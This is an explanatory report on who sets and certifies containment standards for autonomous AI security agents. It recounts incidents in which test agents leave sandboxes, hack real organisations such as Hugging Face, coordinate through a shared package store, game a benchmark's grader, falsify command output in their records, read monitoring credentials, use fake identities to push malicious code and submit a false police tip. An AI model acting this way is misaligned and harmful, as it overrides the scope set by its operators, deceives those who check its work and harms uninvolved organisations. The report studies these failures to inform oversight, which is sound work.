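# Containment standards for autonomous AI security agents: who sets them and who can certify them

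## What are autonomous security agents, containment and standards?

An autonomous security agent is an AI model that uses software tools to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and to exploit or repair them, without a person directing each step. AI laboratories run these agents to measure how dangerous a new model might be, security firms sell them, and criminals use them too. Because these agents are good at getting past barriers, whoever runs one needs to keep its effects inside a set boundary. Containment means the technical and organisational controls that do this.

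Containment failed repeatedly in the summer of 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In October the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which recommends ten voluntary practices.

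### From a model to an agent

Penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does, is a good example of what these agents do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into reconnaissance (learning which machines and services exist), vulnerability scanning, exploitation (using a flaw to get in), privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers), lateral movement (going from one machine to the next) and reporting. For example, a tester hired by an online retailer to test its web shop might find a forgotten login page, get in through an outdated plug-in, read a password in a configuration file and try that password on the database server.

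A language model alone can do none of this, because it only produces text. It can propose a scan, but someone has to run the scan and paste in the result. Early systems worked this way. According to He and colleagues, PentestGPT could reason about an attack and keep track of it across phases while a human operator typed the commands. Models became agents when developers gave them tools for issuing commands, fed the results back automatically and added a memory that lasts for the whole job.

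The software that supplies all this is the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes it as the layer between a model's output and any action in the outside world. The harness runs in a loop, starting by sending the model its instructions and the history so far. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to scan the retailer's server. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the scan if the rules allow it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model finishes the task or reaches its step limit.

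The important moment for containment is between the request and the scan, when the harness can refuse the request, log it or hold it until a person approves. Liu points out that a harness without permission checks lets destructive actions through, and one without a step limit can loop indefinitely. These checks are ordinary software, so an inspector can read and test them in a way that is not yet possible with a model.

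A test of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will perform. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5's score on a set of coding tasks rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when it ran in an agentic loop, which put it ahead of the stronger GPT-4 running without a loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Anyone who certifies an agent has to specify which model and which version of the harness the certificate covers, and both change often.

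The vocabulary is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions given to a model, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. NIST, NSA and CISA use "scaffolding software" for the layer that gives the model tools. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that gives an agent test tasks and grades the results. Recent US government documents also use "SI", for "super intelligence", where almost everyone else uses "AI".

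### Three settings

Security agents work in three settings, and a containment rule that suits one of them can be useless in another.

In a laboratory test, the developer wants to know the most that an attacker could do with a new model. Released models refuse many hacking requests, so the developer weakens the refusals and filters (a test with "reduced safeguards") and gives the agent a simulated network to break into. Every target should be a dummy. Nobody outside the laboratory has agreed to take part, and an attack on any real system is a failure of the test. NIST, NSA and CISA address organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) names unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards as a particular concern.

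When a vendor's agent tests a customer, it deliberately attacks real systems. If the customer is a retailer, people may be shopping on its website during the test, and an agent that crashes the checkout does harm even if it stays within its permitted targets. The owner's permission distinguishes a test from a criminal attack, since both may use the same tools. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes intruders using agent software such as ARTEX and PentAGI against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026) links to earlier coverage of ARTEX as an AI penetration testing tool. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free material on software security, covers commercial and in-house testing platforms.

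A defensive agent runs in a working network, where it watches for intruders, patches flaws or disconnects infected machines. It may do this for months, with standing access and powerful credentials. Isolation is no use because the agent's job is to change live systems, and its most likely accident is a bad change to a machine it was authorized to modify. The closest official text, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, covers the adoption of AI agents in general. CISA (2026) announced in May that six agencies from five countries had issued it.

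Barring an agent from touching live systems is reasonable in a laboratory, but it would prevent vendors and defenders from using the agent for its intended work.

### Sandbox, containment and authorised scope

In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it can use. A typical sandbox is a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with no route to the internet. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes this meaning of the word from others. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises a limited trial of a new product. A cyber range is an environment for practising attack and defence. The laboratory's simulated network is a cyber range, and it may itself run inside a sandbox.

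Containment includes more than the sandbox. Singh and colleagues divide a test apparatus into parts, including the boundary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the stored evidence and the residual risk (whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls). They call the whole apparatus an "AI sandbox", but the older, narrower sense of the term is more useful for distinguishing between controls. In the laboratory case, the sandbox is the virtual machine. Containment also includes the gateway that filters egress (traffic leaving the environment), the decision to keep real passwords off the machine, the alarm for unexpected connections, the switch that stops the agent, and the employee with the authority to use that switch at any hour.

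These controls back each other up. Johnson describes the harness, the host computer and the network as layers that can each block unauthorised access or reveal odd behaviour. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine has left the sandbox, but it is still contained if the gateway stops it. Some risk remains, and a containment requirement has to set, explicitly or implicitly, how much is acceptable.

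Authorised scope is the set of systems an agent has permission to access and the actions it has permission to take. It is often much smaller than what the agent can reach. For example, the retailer's shop exchanges data with a payment company. Once the agent has broken into the shop's server, it can connect to the payment company's machines, perhaps with a working password it found on the way. Those machines are out of scope because the retailer does not own them and cannot authorise anyone to attack them. Human testers handle this through rules of engagement, a written agreement on which targets and methods the client allows.

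NIST, NSA and CISA recommend separate controls for an agent's reach and its scope. They advise operators to limit the agent's access to what its task needs, a principle called least privilege, and to give it instructions that clearly state its scope and restrictions. Limiting access works whatever the model does, as long as the barrier is sound, whereas instructions work only if the model follows them. In a laboratory, the operator can, at least in principle, shrink the agent's reach until it matches the scope. This isn't possible in a penetration test of a live company, because part of the job is to find connections the client had forgotten. Keeping the agent within scope there depends more on instructions and on checks in the harness.

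The three agencies also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but foreseeably could have. If an agent follows commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

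They also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without hacking anything. If the retailer's test agent logs in to the payment company without being told to, it has caused both kinds of incident, even though no sandbox has failed. If the testing firm told it to log in, the event is an ordinary intrusion directed by a person.

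### Standards, guidance and technical regulations

A standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations. The usual distinction between mandatory and voluntary rules comes from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty. According to the US International Trade Administration, the treaty reserves "technical regulation" for mandatory measures that governments impose and "standard" for voluntary ones. However, *Key Definitions* (2022), a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that the standards bodies' own vocabulary allows a standard to be either mandatory or voluntary.

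Under the WTO's definitions, a rule that test agents must run behind a filtering gateway is a standard when a standards body publishes it, and becomes a technical regulation when a government makes compliance compulsory. Governments often do this, and on its *Technical barriers to trade* page, the WTO strongly encourages them to base their measures on international standards.

The line between a mandatory technical regulation and a voluntary standard can be hard to draw. Mexico challenged American rules that let companies sell tuna without a "dolphin-safe" label but set conditions for using it. *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers* recounts how the case depended on the meaning of "mandatory". A dissenting panel member classed the scheme as a voluntary standard, but Mexico's view that it was a technical regulation eventually prevailed. A containment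 label could raise the same difficulty if no customer would buy an agent without one.

Guidance is advice on good practice, and it often comes before a standard. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the institute's role as producing voluntary guidelines that inform industry-led standards. Guidance is usually a poor basis for certification. In the extreme case of ISO 26000, the international text on social responsibility, ANSI (2010) relayed the warning that any certification to it would be a misuse. The October practices, for example, advise operators to limit an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" (an allowlist is a list of the only addresses the agent may contact). A laboratory that judges an allowlist impossible has arguably followed the advice, so an assessor would have no grounds to fail it.

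### From a requirement to a certificate

Suppose a standards body removes those last two words and publishes the rule as a firm requirement. Someone then has to check whether a given laboratory meets it. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade* uses the term "conformity assessment" for such checks, whether the requirement is a mandatory regulation or a voluntary standard. The assessor might inspect the gateway's settings, run a program that tries to contact forbidden addresses, and record which attempts succeed. The laboratory may be allowed to assess itself. OWASP, for instance, has no certification body and accepts companies' self-assessments.

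The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The certifier decides whether the assessor's findings are good enough and, if they are, issues the certificate in its own name.

Accreditation is formal recognition by an accreditation body, usually a national one, that a certifier works to international standards for competence and impartiality. For the gateway rule, accreditation ought to cover whether the certifier's staff can recognise a leaking gateway. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the national bodies and has taken over the work of two older international associations. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

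ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. It does not accredit certifiers either, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*. Independent and largely private firms issue the certificates under their own names and are responsible for them, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains. Many people assume that ISO awards the certificates because they carry the name of the standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. A company that advertises an agent as "ISO certified" has therefore not disclosed which firm examined the agent or whether anyone had assessed that firm.

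All of these roles have been filled for decades in quality management. It is still an open question who can set containment requirements for agents that can break into computer systems, and who can certify that an operator meets them.

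## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time and did not connect it to its test until 20 July, a week later.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from May to the end of July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Two METR investigators and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Almost everything known about the human decisions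 in this case therefore comes from OpenAI.

### The test and its sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a specified vulnerability. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use.

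Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet. Agents installed software packages from an internally hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. OpenAI intended this as a protection, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public package sites directly. But Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and many sandboxes used the same instance with a shared credential. Artifactory was the one service every agent could reach, so the isolation depended on none of them misusing it.

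### Warnings from May to July

The misuse began in training, weeks before the test. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was unintentionally impossible. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added more, using the package store as a message board. They did not need to exploit any flaw, because the shared credential already let them write files.

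By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that got them onto the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. This was arguably already a control incident under the three US agencies' October definition.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator powers over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its report. It has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

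The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw, reported it to JFrog and built a fresh copy of Artifactory.

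The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It had repaired a flaw in a program, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service connected to the internet.

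### From the restart to Hugging Face

The earliest transcripts that METR examined begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, an agent reached an outside website roughly three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt Artifactory. This started the incident's main message board, where 53 agents posted more than 1,100 messages within three hours.

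On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox, gained full control of the virtual machine around it and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection at first, but the agent then got round them through Artifactory. OpenAI's several barriers could not back each other up when a single service offered a way past them.

The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login, and used it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, first to read internal passwords and then to run their own commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrative access in several parts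 of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for databases and the company's internal messaging.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, which reduced activity. METR could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by locking the agents out.

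### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Some of that day's agents ran on a different unreleased model. They had used key material that earlier agents left in Artifactory to regain administrator access, so withdrawing only the first model would not have closed the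 breach.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the intrusion.

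OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

### How the agents behaved

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

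The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find out there how the test's automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They then spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts this way, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag and passed, and the attack gained them nothing.

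The agents were also well organised, though not always efficient. One took over the notes of another that was running out of budget, then handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information for the group. METR believes that the agents together reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. A containment test that puts a single agent in a sandbox would probably not have shown what they could do together.

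METR reports that the instructions for each task clearly allowed only the specified vulnerability. The agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem) often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope. One agent noted this but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". A few agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Still, of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack got going, over 90% joined in. METR searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

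Early coverage was milder. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had not known they were hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's post-mortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was judging from what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, whereas METR could read their reasoning, which is better evidence of what they understood about their limits. But METR's transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

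### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they went to Hugging Face for the test answers. The August technical report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, is closer to METR's account, since it accepts that most agents already had the right flag and were trying to satisfy the grader.

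METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, so these numbers are rough. The difference matters for test design because hiding the answers protects against agents trying to steal them, but does little against agents that already have the answer and are trying to deceive whoever is marking it.

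The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to, but says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record show false command output. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed one word but printed another.

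Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave METR. But METR guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published, so they could not address the discrepancy. An assessor who had to rely on an operator's logs would need to know which records an agent could alter.

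### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

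The agents' persistence made matters worse, as they rarely gave up, even on tasks that may be impossible to solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

Even more of the tasks may be impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, OpenAI's models have been marked correct on some tasks that have no legitimate solution, and their scores on the benchmark have overstated what they can do.

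The test environment was also poorly isolated. OpenAI concedes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that have internet access of their own. OpenAI had also left out protections that its public products have. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that these attempts can become more than 100 times less frequent when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of the public version of ChatGPT.

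This striking result supports the view that an assessor has to examine the model and harness together. It is less reassuring about safety. OpenAI publishes no absolute rates, and it describes a similar result with Codex, its coding agent, as preliminary. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Cutting 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would still leave seven, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials. Although this estimate is crude, because the agents drew each other in and a handful might never have formed a group, a containment requirement could not rest on the prompt alone.

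OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would work in an unfamiliar one.

### What critics say OpenAI left out

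Some of the criticism concerns the tone of OpenAI's July disclosure, whose title was about partnering with Hugging Face. Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She objected to describing it as a partnership when Hugging Face had caught someone attacking its systems.

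Other critics want more evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and contains no code and no real messages from the July board. Hugging Face included code in its own post-mortem. The complaint about messages is only partly fair, because OpenAI printed several in the summary it published that day. The missing prompt is a more serious gap. METR's description of the instructions partly fills it, but outsiders need the exact wording to judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents where to stop.

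The account of the earlier months may also be incomplete. In September, Willison (2026) drew attention to an undisclosed attack that OpenAI agents made in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. OpenAI's August report covers May in some detail but does not mention the attack.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasizes that OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have".

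Neither document explains why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded such questions. They may still come up in Alabama, where the attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios.

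## How else have agents crossed boundaries during evaluations?

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier before they could attack Hugging Face. In nearly all the other cases that came to light in 2026, agents reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open. One outside testing firm did this by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did it deliberately.

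### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. The search began on 23 July and had found three by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for AI laboratories. The two victims Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the incidents.

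Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve a flag from a dummy machine. In the prompt, Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The agent did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. It also ran with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Irregular had invented a company for it to attack, but a real company happened to have a website under the same name. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it worked out that the company was real and continued anyway. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records, which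 the company had not mentioned in July.

Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to buy a phone number so it could sign up for one. It first tried to pay with credentials for online payment services, then looked for cryptocurrency, and finally found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

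In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

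### Were the models at fault too?

In July Anthropic attributed these incidents mostly to operational problems. The prompt had told Claude that everything was simulated, so it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript, changing the evidence it saw each time. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint also looks less impressive now, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to the evidence, attacking much less often when the researchers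 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict behaviour on the real internet. Even so, 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model to notice a missing boundary. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

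### Meta, Google and Irregular's account

Much less is known about the cases at Meta and Google. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a Meta statement blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The Information, a technology news site, cited sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal environment.

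*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the Google case from statements the company gave to Reuters and The Guardian in September. During tests at Irregular in May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it had found in public repositories in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had treated the sites as within the scope of its test. According to Google, the model stopped in all three cases, but only after getting in. Google reportedly had not announced the incidents because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Raftari found no technical report from Google, so outsiders cannot check what made Gemini stop or what it had accessed by then.

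The evidence supports the claim that several incidents trace back to Irregular. Anthropic says one partner built all four of its tests, and Meta and Google both named the firm. The trade site ComplexDiscovery adds a case involving OpenAI's models, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. This case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the problem came from a single scenario in which the agent helps a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers checked whether anyone was using the name they had invented, but missed a little-known website. They gave the agent the dummy target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed on that target. Irregular says the real site was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily have broken in. It also says such incidents occur in fewer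 than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that its other customers' disclosures describe the same issue.

This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident, and Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation". But it does not fit everything Anthropic found. Anthropic reports that its three July incidents each used a different fictional scenario, so the open connection extended beyond the one exercise with the unlucky name. Irregular nearly concedes this when it says that most of the issues it discovered were due to internet access controls.

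Irregular also objected to the term "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The objection is fair, since no barrier separated the agents from the internet. But this also means several of the world's best-resourced AI companies used a supplier's test environment without finding out it was online. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

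### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

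In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events.

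That agent was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

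Agents in the AISI runs found each other, as OpenAI's had. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had needed an internal package store to find each other, whereas AISI's could use a public website.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July and nobody had been watching the runs live. By then a maintainer had already refused to approve the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI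 has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

As in the OpenAI case, part of the explanation is that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within its scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction.

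None of the agents tried to break out of its virtual machine. The sandbox protected AISI but was not designed to protect anyone else.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Agents can misuse permitted access in work much more ordinary than hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer incidents. Its judgement is hard to check because it named none of the organisations and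 gave few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The best-documented case, which the police confirmed, occurred on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description.

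It is debatable whether the model exceeded its authorised scope. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Inventing evidence in a murder case is surely destructive, but whoever wrote the instructions was probably thinking of damage to websites.

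The tip did no known harm, because it ended up marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was actually 81 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. If that is right, detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference.

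### Three kinds of boundary failure

Raftari distinguishes a boundary that agents defeat from one that a misconfiguration leaves open. AISI's case requires a third category because its connection was open on purpose.

| Kind of failure | Cases | What a requirement should demand |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary broken | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face; Claude's use of link shorteners | Skilled attacks on the barrier, repeated as models improve |
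| Boundary missing by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents at Irregular; Meta; Google | Proof before and during each run that the environment is closed |
| Permitted access used beyond authorised scope | AISI; most of Anthropic's October cases | Limits on individual actions, with live monitoring |

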